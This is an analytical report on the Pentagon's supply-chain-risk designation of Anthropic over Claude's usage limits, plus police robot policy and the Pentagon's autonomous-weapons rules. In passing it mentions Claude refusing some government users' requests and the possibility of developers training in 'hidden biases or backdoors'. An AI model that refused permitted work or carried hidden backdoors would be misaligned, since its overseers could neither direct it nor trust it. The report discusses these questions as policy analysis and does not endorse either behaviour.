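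The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, which officials linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

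Lin concluded that they had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found procedural failures. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had assessed it while negotiating the contract.

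Her ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. She wrote that it remained free to choose its supplier.

### The meaning of "manipulate"

Hegseth made his second designation under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

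On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will disrupt or otherwise affect how a technology works by sabotaging it, maliciously adding a function that the user does not want, extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words before it, and so means something underhand. Katsas gave it the broader sense of "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how Claude functions, and he called manipulation in this sense a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions",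 but in his view the law applies regardless of a supplier's motives.

This reasoning did not require Anthropic to be able to alter an installed model. The company cannot do so, which had defeated the Pentagon's case in California, but it trains the model beforehand and will train the next one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which criticises the decision in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the judges found this sufficient, together with the theoretical possibility of updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might change Claude's design to stop it performing security work, as quoted by the Associated Press (2026).

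Henderson thought that Congress had meant subversive or deceptive interference, which did not include a company openly enforcing known restrictions on its own product. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. That is almost certainly a mistake, because she would then have had nothing to dissent from on that point.

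The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any kind of control, it already includes sabotage and malicious code, and Congress had no need to mention them. The consequences of that broad reading favour Henderson, because every software company controls how its product works and could be covered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would become a security risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The law does limit the secretary's power by requiring a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority readily accepted Hegseth's finding.

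Katsas held that his ruling was compatible with Lin's because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary", which implies hostility, while the 2018 law applies to "any person", so a supplier could be a risk under the 2018 law but not under Section 3252.

It does not explain why Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed over free speech. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had acted because the company refused a contract term. The timing supports Katsas, because the Pentagon first demanded that term months before Amodei's essay. Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" support Lin. The breadth of the ban does too, because a contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems but not why the Federal Housing Finance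 Agency had to stop using it.

### Since the September ruling

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives this one a better chance than most because the issues are new, one judge dissented and another court reached a conflicting result. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

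For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Hegseth announced a much broader boycott in February, but the government's lawyers stopped defending it before Lin struck it down.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. RedState's account of the case contradicts him on weapons development, which it lists among the uses that Anthropic allowed.

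### What other developers agreed to

Hegseth's January order left AI companies little room to negotiate, and Hegseth told Amodei that no other AI company had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon on 27 February.

It is hard to judge how far that deal restrains the Pentagon. Lin's order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on, and quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that it was "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the night Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his description needs support from the contract. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its behalf in their personal capacities.

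### Who should decide what is lawful?

The Pentagon's principle has a strong argument behind it: in a democracy, voters can remove the people who decide how to use the army, but not the head of a software company. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If every supplier added its own limits, an army would have a different policy on the use of force for each supplier, and that supplier's lawyers could interpret it.

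Anthropic nonetheless behaved better than SpaceX did in Ukraine. It put its limits in writing in advance, kept them unchanged and offered an orderly exit. It did not cut off Claude in the middle of an operation that relied on it.

The weakness of "all lawful uses" is that the executive usually decides what is lawful before anyone else can. The American requirement for human judgment over the use of force is a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress could pass a stricter law and judges could enforce it, but they often learn of military operations late, if at all. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war must weigh the danger that a model shuts down against the danger that it identifies targets that don't exist. Leaving that decision to them is sensible when both respect the law. But Amodei feared a government that did not respect it, and a leader who sent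 autonomous weapons against his own citizens would claim that the order was lawful.

### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

An army of robots has few people who can refuse an order. A developer partly makes up for this when it refuses in advance to build or license certain functions. The developer is also outside the chain of command, so a president cannot dismiss it as he can a general.

Anthropic's refusal proved a weak check on the Pentagon, which had another supplier within hours. Anthropic also could not see how officers used the copies of its model they already had. One company's refusal mostly delays a determined government, unless its model is far better than the rest or its competitors also refuse. The refusal's more reliable effect was publicity, since far fewer people would otherwise know that the Pentagon wanted the clause.

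Refusal is also expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could bear the loss. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small firm that writes targeting software for one army has no civilian customers to make up for lost military business, and it is more likely than Anthropic to work directly on weapons.

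Engineers who can train a model to refuse autonomous killing could also train it to favour their employer, or to fail when a particular customer needs it. Michael's warning about "hidden biases or backdoors" was therefore reasonable in general. But it applies to every developer of such models, as the government conceded, so excluding one developer does not reduce the danger. Inspecting models more closely and having a tested substitute ready would do more to reduce it.

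MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026) reports that a group of former national security officials proposed a simpler settlement to Lin. They said Anthropic may configure its product as it likes for lawful uses, and the Pentagon may decline to buy it. Ordinary procurement rules already allow this, and it respects both principles by letting the government decide what its forces do and the company decide what it makes. Neither can force the other, though citizens would still depend on at least one capable supplier saying no.

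The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this settlement harder to reach because it lets the government label a company a security risk for openly refusing some uses of its model. Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly what it would not permit, and Katsas treated the restrictions it built into Claude as proof of manipulation. A developer that trained the same refusals into its model without disclosing them would break the same law, but officials would have to discover them first. The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to disclose less about how their models will behave, even though commanders need to know more.

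## Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

American police killed a man with a robot almost ten years before Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over autonomous weapons. An operator steered the robot remotely on a police chief's orders, so it was not autonomous. Since then, most arguments about police robots have been about who may give such an order and whether elected politicians should forbid it in advance.

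### The Dallas killing

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers during a rally in Dallas against police brutality. Officers cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him, then killed him with explosives carried by a remotely operated robot. No American police force had killed someone this way before, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

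David Brown, the police chief, said soon afterwards that he had made the decision himself. He explained that negotiations had failed and that he wanted to end the continuing threat (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2018). FOX 2 Detroit's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* says that command staff agreed to use the robot. Both accounts can be true, and both place the decision inside the police department.

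In his reported reasons, Brown cited the danger Johnson posed but no rule written for robots. He had little need for such a rule, because American courts judge police force by whether it was reasonable in the circumstances, and officers may generally kill a person who poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury. This test depends far more on the threat than on the weapon, so Brown could treat the robot much as he would have treated a rifle.

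Every police shooting must go before a grand jury, the district attorney said in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury is a panel of citizens who hear evidence in private and decide whether to bring charges. In January 2018, the grand jury in this case declined to charge any of the officers, ending an investigation that the Dallas Observer said had lasted more than 18 months. Because grand juries do not publish their reasoning, the decision gives the next police chief no guidance on when a robot may kill.

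The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations. D Magazine asked the police whether they would now release details of the decision to use the robot, and got no answer. Without those records, outsiders cannot judge whether the talks had really broken down or whether Brown could have waited.

The Dallas police chief held nearly every power over the robot that night. His officers had the robot, steered it and could have stopped it, and no satellite company could cut their connection to it. Only a court could hold him to account, and it could do so only after the robot had been used.

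### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco's politicians took up the question in 2022 because a state law required them to. Assembly Bill 481, passed the year before, required every police force in California to list its equipment that counts as military and state how it used that equipment (Symon, 2022, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*). Local elected officials then had to approve those uses. In San Francisco, this was the responsibility of the Board of Supervisors, the eleven-member city council. The police department's list included robots.

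Supervisor Aaron Peskin first amended the draft policy to bar robots from using force against anyone. The police replaced his wording with a rule that allowed robots to kill when the risk of death to the public or to officers was imminent and outweighed any other available option. Before voting, the supervisors added that officers must first try other tactics or conclude that these would fail, and that only a few senior officers could authorise using a robot to kill.

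This wording mostly repeated what the law on deadly force already allowed. Its main addition was the list of people who could give the order. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) cites the Dallas siege as the precedent. In a similar siege, a San Francisco commander would probably have been free to do what Brown did.

The board approved the policy on 29 November by 8 votes to 3. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police chief William Scott thanked the supervisors for their "overwhelming support" and called lethal robots "a last resort option".

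After a week of protests, the board voted unanimously on 6 December to ban the use of robots for deadly force for now and sent the question back to a committee (Associated Press, *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now*, 2022). Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it would set for other cities (Police Magazine, *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force*, 2022). Dean Preston, who led the opposition, argued in the press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* that police were already killing record numbers of people and should not be given new tools to do so. A critic in Symon's article countered that the supervisors did not care whether officers' lives were at risk.

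The supervisors had learned that week what voters thought, though nobody had learned anything new about robots. The people of Dallas had no chance to tell their police chief what they thought beforehand. The main benefit of the state law is that it gave voters that chance, by making police write down what they wanted to do and ask for permission in public before an emergency.

The ban is still a fairly weak control. A later majority can lift it. It also works only as an order, since the police kept the robots with their capabilities unchanged. An officer who broke the rule during a siege would face discipline or a lawsuit afterward.

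### The case for armed police robots

When an armed man is behind a locked door, police can first send in a robot with a camera or a telephone, which puts a machine at risk instead of an officer. Officers who are not in danger can also take more time, which often helps in a siege. If the man starts shooting hostages, police may want a way to stop him faster than a team could fight its way in.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, used a version of this argument when he vetoed Assembly Bill 2681 in September 2024. The bill would have banned making, selling or operating a robot fitted with a weapon. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed and barricaded suspects. Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, are meant to hurt or incapacitate, though they occasionally kill. Newsom said such robots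 could drive suspects into the open or protect officers.

ACLU California Action (2024), a civil liberties group, pointed out that both chambers had passed the bill without a "no" vote. Police organisations objected at the last minute because the bill had no exception for police, according to Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill*.

Newsom's example supports an exception for tear gas but not for killing, and a narrower bill could have met his objection. An officer who faces a gun may shoot to save himself, but a robot's operator is out of range and has to justify killing by pointing to a threat to somebody else. Brown could do so because Johnson had killed five people and other officers were nearby. Rescuing hostages would be an even better reason, but the operator would see the room only through a camera and could easily hit the hostages.

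### What the makers promised

Eight weeks before San Francisco's first vote, Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, and five other firms promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, said in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that he was worried about individuals who fitted weapons to robots they had bought, and that the public had to be able to trust the technology. The Robot Report noted that such people had posted videos of their work, and that some of the robots came from firms that signed the letter.

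The pledge covers only the makers' conduct, so it does not bind a customer who bolts a gun onto a robot. Some Americans now sell robots with flamethrowers, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. The signatories also said they did not object to the existing technologies governments use to defend themselves and uphold the law, so they were not criticising what the Dallas police did. A maker can partly enforce the pledge by writing it into the terms of sale and refusing updates or repairs to customers who break it, but like Anthropic, it first has to find out about the breach.

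In June 2022, Axon, the company that makes the Taser stun gun, announced that it would develop drones carrying Tasers and station them in schools and other places where a mass shooting might happen, with cameras streaming live video from all around. Within days, nine members of its ethics board resigned. The board had 13 members, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The nine said in Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) that Axon had broken a commitment to consult them before making the announcement.

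Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the Taser drone project. He said he had wanted to start a public discussion, and that the ethics board members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Friedman, one of those members, replied in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon could not have produced anything for a couple of years, so it had no reason to bypass the board.

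The board members had no power to stop the drone. The publicity from their resignation led Axon to pause the project, which the company could easily resume. Reilly reported in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director had sat on the board, concluded that manufacturers are a useful "pressure point" when police are hard to hold to account.

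By 2026 the EFF was less hopeful about relying on manufacturers. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026), an EFF article reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, quotes a podcast interview with Adam Bry, who runs Skydio, one of the largest US suppliers of police drones. Bry said his company had been wrong to suggest that it would prevent the military from arming its drones, and that it was "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans. Bry was talking about soldiers, and Guariglia's fear that armed police drones will follow is a guess. But Guariglia is right that a company's ethics are a poor substitute for a law, because the next chief executive can change them.

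### State laws in 2026

Ohio passed a law in July 2026 that bans lethal weapons on police drones. It also requires a warrant for a drone search wherever officers would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). The ban may still allow Tasers and tear gas. The law is an exception to Guariglia's claim, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026), published that November, that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. But it covers only drones, and only in one state.

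A bill in the Massachusetts House of Representatives, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would go much further. Anyone who knowingly makes, sells, owns or operates a robot with a weapon would spend at least 18 months in custody. The bill's definition of a weapon includes tear gas and projectiles such as rubber bullets. Police could still use an armed robot to deal with explosives, or to destroy property when somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and could train for these uses.

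An officer could therefore use a robot to break down a door and reach a hostage, but not to kill a gunman, as in Dallas, or to fire tear gas at a barricaded suspect, the use Newsom wanted to protect. The bill also forbids everyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person. That clause will matter more if police acquire humanoids strong enough to hold someone down.

Several provisions deal with the secrecy that followed the Dallas killing. Police would have to file quarterly reports listing every use of an armed robot, including the target, the purpose and whether they had a warrant. The state would publish these reports once a year. People could sue over violations.

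The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's notice *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). Boston Dynamics had testified for an equivalent bill in the state senate. The company has a commercial reason to want a ban, because it would bind competitors that never signed the pledge. The senate's formal session ended on 31 July without a vote, and at the end of August LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill in committee.

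### Patrol and surveillance

Most police robots only do surveillance, so public disputes are mostly about what they record. Patrol robots often have high-definition cameras that stream live video, according to EFF's *Drones and Robots*. New York's police bought two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots in 2023, two years after public anger made them give up an earlier one.

The same is broadly true in China. In early 2025, police in Shenzhen took a humanoid made by a local company, EngineAI, on street patrols, where it mostly waved at passers-by. Police in Wenzhou tried out a ball-shaped robot in late 2024, and reports listed net guns and tear gas among its equipment. That would make it a machine for using force, though the list does not show that police have used it on anyone.

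The same law that brought lethal robots before San Francisco's supervisors in 2022 brought drones before the city's police commission in October 2026. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes the hearing. The police wanted to fly drones for emergencies, investigations, training and "community outreach". Their draft policy prohibited random surveillance and tracking protests or other activities protected by the First Amendment. Officers would delete footage after 30 days unless an investigation needed it. Residents asked for a warrant requirement, but the commissioners sent the policy to talks with the police union without one.

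A warrant rule would have required a judge's approval before a flight. Sonoma County's drone program shows why residents wanted one. The county began using drones in 2019 to look for local code violations, and the American Civil Liberties Union later found that officials had made hundreds of searches over private property without warrants. The county now faces a lawsuit.

Letting police use drones for surveillance can also make it easier for them to use force later. Once a city has bought drones, trained pilots and built landing sites, arming the drones may take little more than a new attachment and a new policy. California's law helps guard against this because police need approval for how they use their equipment as well as for buying it.

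### Many police forces, few suppliers

Unlike an army, which has one chain of command, the around 18,000 police agencies in the United States answer to different mayors, sheriffs and councils. Most of these agencies are small. No single official can order all their robots to do anything, which would be a valuable protection if a government ever wanted to use them to break up protests. But thousands of chiefs can each write their own rules, and a careless rule may go unnoticed until somebody is hurt.

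Local politicians can also refuse to pay for police robots, but this works less well than it should because police have many other sources of money for technology, as the EFF observed during the Axon dispute. Courts have more power over police than over soldiers abroad. A judge can require a warrant, throw out illegally gathered evidence or award damages to the people officers filmed, though most of this happens months after the drone flight.

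Shared suppliers undo some of the protection that comes from having so many separate police forces. Skydio provides fleets of drones to police departments, and Flock Safety sells camera networks to cities including San Francisco and Stockton. When the supplier hosts the software and stores the video, the police use a system that the supplier runs. One update can then change what drones do in hundreds of towns, as when Flock enabled its drones to read licence plates. A security flaw in a popular model would expose all its owners at once. The Pentagon tests each update to AI models before using it, but a town with thirty police officers probably has nobody who could do the same.

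A city that objects to its supplier can cancel the contract, as one group urged San Francisco to do with Skydio. The city would be safer if the contract let it delay updates, move its recordings elsewhere and see a log of everyone who had viewed them, including the supplier's staff.

These local controls don't apply to federal officers. In April 2026 a federal court struck down a California law that would have forced masked immigration agents to identify themselves. That summer, California legislators tried to stop Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents from wearing electric shock gloves. CalMatters' *California Democrats Race to Ban Electric Shock Gloves Before ICE Buys Them* (2026) quotes the law professor Vikram Amar, who said that states "simply can't regulate how federal officers do their jobs".

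The same objection would probably apply to robots. In *Trump Is Adding Terrifying Robotic Technology to His Arsenal Against Americans*, Lawrence (2026) writes that ICE plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on Boston Dynamics' robots. Her newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and she argues that ICE could arm the robots but doesn't show that it intends to. If ICE did arm them, Massachusetts would struggle to prosecute the agents, even under its own bill and even though the manufacturer is based there. Congress and the federal courts could still act, and Boston Dynamics could refuse to service the robots.

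## The Pentagon's rules and its planned robot command

Unlike the police, the American armed forces have one line of command, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the officers who head the combatant commands. According to The Korea Times, there are 11 of these commands, each responsible for a region or a specific task. The Army, Navy and other services recruit troops and buy equipment, including robots such as drones, but mostly do not direct operations. After a service buys a drone, a combatant commander decides where to use it.

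In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth announced a new command for robots.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers lethal and non-lethal weapons. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed machines and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

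The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies from the design stage, so engineers must build weapons that allow for it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles might need only an officer to switch it on, while a drone that hunts trucks near a town might need someone to check each truck. The flexible wording can cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

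Other design requirements are more definite. Operators must be able to see which actions they will perform and which the machine will perform, and they need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Engineers must protect the weapon against tampering and against interference by "unauthorized parties". These safeguards deal with accidents and hackers, but the directive does not require any technical barrier to stop a commander from misusing a weapon. A commander who did so would violate his general duty to follow the law of war.

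### Three officials and two approvals

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before it is put into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before operational use.

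Before development, the officials mainly examine designs and plans. They check that people will be able to exercise judgment, that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need results from realistic tests. They must also verify that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly and that someone will watch for changes that might make the weapon fail.

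The under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. He therefore has a say in whether an autonomous weapon enters development and in what the Pentagon demands from the companies that might supply its software.

Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets;
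- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example a radio beam that stalls an engine.

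The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is especially broad. Software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. An operator who approves every suggestion within two seconds still formally makes that decision, so the deference to AI that Andrew Hoskins described would not trigger a review.

Under the directive, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but choosing a model of tank is too general to count as selecting a target. If an American unit sent something like Ukraine's Hornet to an approximate area to find any Russian trucks there, the drone would almost certainly count as autonomous and need senior approval.

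An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures do. Combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon beyond what its approval allows. Without new approval, for example, an officer may not let a drone approved as semi-autonomous choose its own targets. But somebody has to judge which software updates count as substantial, and a unit that updates its drones every few weeks has a strong reason to call each update minor.

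### Waivers, and what Congress learns

If there is an "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define such a need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Since the summer of 2026, the deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, has also overseen the office responsible for developing, buying and fielding uncrewed systems across the department, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He is therefore responsible both for getting robots into service and for deciding when they may skip the review.

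Congress has no vote on a waiver, but the secretary must report it within 30 days, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The secretary must give the reason, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last, though he may put some of this in a classified annex. A weapon could be in combat for a month before any legislator hears that it skipped the review.

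According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must also tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, with his reasons, and report every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. The waiver law also applies to any successor to the directive, but if a new directive abolished the senior review, there would be no waivers to report. Congress would learn that the review had been abolished, but not about each weapon that would once have needed one.

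The public knows very little about how the review has worked. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. Without a list of decisions, outsiders can't tell whether the review has discouraged engineers from proposing dangerous weapons or officials have classified borderline ones as semi-autonomous.

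The evidence is better on how the Pentagon follows its general guidance on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But an approval process that relies on such principles needs people who know them, and the office that helps teach them to staff had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

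### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs weapons, while the joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News got access to the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried its report.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as a human initiating an action. It then describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An attack that now needs a person to start it would then go ahead unless someone stopped it, so an operator who was distracted, overloaded or cut off would in effect consent to it.

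The chapter also warns that fast-moving wars and rivals' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine cautions against relying on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years, which suggests the work began before Trump returned to office.

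The directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It provides a way to approve weapons that choose their own targets, and the Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which may well describe what American forces do now. Another official misdescribed the directive in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under it a human operator has always been in the loop.

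### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review the directive every year. The new version must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

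The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish "a lawful objective". On a plain reading, a program cannot be part of the chain, and an order with an unlawful purpose falls outside it. But the memorandum does not specify who decides whether a purpose is lawful, or what a robot should do when its rightful commander gives an unlawful order. A standard clause at the end also prevents citizens from enforcing the memorandum in court.

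The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum came three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It would not have helped the Ukrainian drone crews whom SpaceX slowed down that October, because it protects AI systems used by Americans and the crews' problem was with a satellite link.

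These provisions would take away some of the power that companies hold over military robots, and most people would probably welcome that during a war. But they would return that power to the government without adding any new check on its use. The memorandum also calls for AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can direct its behaviour towards given objectives. Lawful commanders need robots to be steerable, but this would be just as useful to a commander who was acting unlawfully.

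### Senators' questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked whether America's enemies might trigger such accidents to make allies close their bases to American forces, and whether the Pentagon had told those allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked how the new directive would prevent errors by software that recommends targets to people.

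That last question points to a gap in the directive, which does not cover such software because it is not itself a weapon. NOTUS reports that early in the Iran war American forces mistakenly hit a school, apparently because outdated data marked it as a military site. A careful rule about when a drone may fire would not prevent an officer from sending it to the wrong building.

Gallego asked Hegseth to answer by 26 June, but had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. His six questions are mostly about weapons that hit the wrong people by accident or through enemy interference, and he did not ask what would stop an American official from deliberately using them against the wrong people.

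Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be outdated within six months. That is a fair reason to update the rules often, and the yearly review may help, but it is a weaker reason to keep the main safeguards in a document that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Congress could put the lasting principles into law and leave the technical details to the department.

The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would do part of this. It would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The draft defines that judgment no better than the directive does. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was not very worried about the rewrite, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons.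 But he too thought Congress should require by law that people decide when to use force. Reliability would not settle who controls the weapons, since even a perfectly reliable weapon would carry out orders from someone who should not be in command.

### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

Trump's deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and it is not publicly clear whether Hegseth met it. Journalists who covered the Pentagon's robot plans between late September and early December did not mention a new directive, and the January 2023 version is still the latest known. The public therefore does not know what the rewrite contains, or whether it keeps the senior review.

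The lack of news is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, since the targeting doctrine stayed out of public view for about two months. But the Pentagon published the 2023 directive and must tell Congress about any change to it, so a new version would be hard to keep secret for long.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, in a speech to junior officers and enlisted troops at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September. An officer with four stars, the highest rank in peacetime, is to lead it. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities". A service such as the Navy has its own budget, buys its own equipment and manages its members' careers, so the phrase suggests the command would have similar powers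 over robots. Hegseth also promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

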